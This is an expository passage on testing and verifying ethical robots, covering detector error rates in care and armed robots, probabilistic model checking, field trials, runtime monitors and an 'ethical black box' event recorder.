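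Asking twice also makes the robot more likely to withhold help the patient wants. If the detector mistakes 10 percent of agreements for refusals, this happens 0.8 times a day when the robot asks once and about 1.5 times when it asks twice. When the robot offers to wash someone's hair, missing a refusal is probably the worse mistake. After a fall, missing an agreement may be worse, because the patient could be left on the floor.

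A robot's ability to detect distress is even harder to test. A researcher can check a recording to find out whether a patient said no, but two nurses watching the same patient may disagree about how distressed the patient is. When they disagree, the detector's error rate depends on whose judgement the researchers treat as correct.

For an armed robot, a small error rate can be disastrous if most of the people it sees are civilians. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in an area are combatants. The robot recognises 95 percent of combatants and mistakes 1 percent of civilians for combatants. On average, it will label 9.5 combatants and 9.9 civilians as combatants. More than half of the people it labels as combatants are then civilians, and even a governor that enforced its rules perfectly would not protect them.

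Engineers can include such errors in a model. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) argues that uncertainty about the environment calls for *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates how likely an event is as well as whether it can happen. The paper applies the method to a drone, using figures from small simulations. For the care robot, the checker could report a 95 percent chance of a breach within a month, while an ordinary check that treated the detector's readings as true would report a pass. The accuracy of the result depends on the 5 percent figure, which may come from tests on people who speak more clearly than the patient.

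### Field trials

A trial with real people tests perception, reasoning and movement together. But if the robot's detector misses one refusal in 20, researchers would need about 59 refusals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a miss. With five refusals, the robot has a 77 percent chance of catching all of them.

Bremner and colleagues describe one trial from each of their five experiments and say it is typical of several. These trials show that the robot can do what the researchers designed it to do, but not how reliably it would do so.

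Staff who pretend to refuse during a test will probably say a clear "no", while a patient with dementia may turn away, push the robot's arm aside or say nothing. Researchers also can't ethically stage some of the most important cases, such as leaving an injured person on the floor to see whether the robot calls for help. They have to use actors or simulation, and neither shows exactly how the robot's sensors would respond to a real injury.

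### Monitors and event recorders

After deployment, a *runtime monitor* can check whether the conditions engineers assumed when they verified the robot still hold. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write down these assumptions once, and software uses them both to set up the model checker's tests and to create the monitor. If an assumption stops holding, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor can react.

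Suppose a team verified a care robot on the assumption that it always learns within ten seconds whether the patient agrees. If speech recognition crashes, the monitor can alert a nurse and stop the robot from starting anything that needs consent. But if speech recognition mistakes "no" for "go", the monitor detects no fault because an answer arrived on time. To catch this error, it would need a separate source of information, such as a sensor that detects the patient pushing the robot away.

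Monitoring the rules themselves has the same weakness. A monitor can start a four-minute timer when the robot detects a fall and raise an alarm if there has been no call before it runs out. But if the robot's camera misses the fall, the timer never starts. A fall detector in the patient's smartwatch could start the timer without relying on the camera.

An *event recorder* helps people find out afterwards what went wrong. Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder. Bremner and colleagues built a version into their ethical layer. With a time stamp on every item, it records:

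- where the robots were;
- which tasks the layer considered, and how each one scored;
- what the agent believed;
- which rule it applied, and why it preferred the task it chose.

An investigator can use this record to find out why a robot failed to protect someone. The robot may not have predicted the danger, may have found no better task, or may have chosen well but arrived too late. Each failure needs a different repair. Bremner and colleagues want outsiders to have access to such data. When they wrote, manufacturers of partly autonomous vehicles with data recorders let only their own experts see the recordings.

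Because the log records what the care robot believed, a missed refusal would appear as consent, and the robot would appear to have followed the rule. Nobody would have a reason to investigate unless the patient complained, and a patient with dementia might not remember. An investigator would need the original sound or video to find the error. Recordings of a patient being washed or dressed create a serious privacy problem, so the team has to decide how long to keep them and who may open them. The team could store only the few seconds around each request for consent, encrypt them, and delete them after a fixed period unless someone reports a problem. Staff could also listen to a small random sample, with the patient's permission, to estimate how many refusals the robot is missing.
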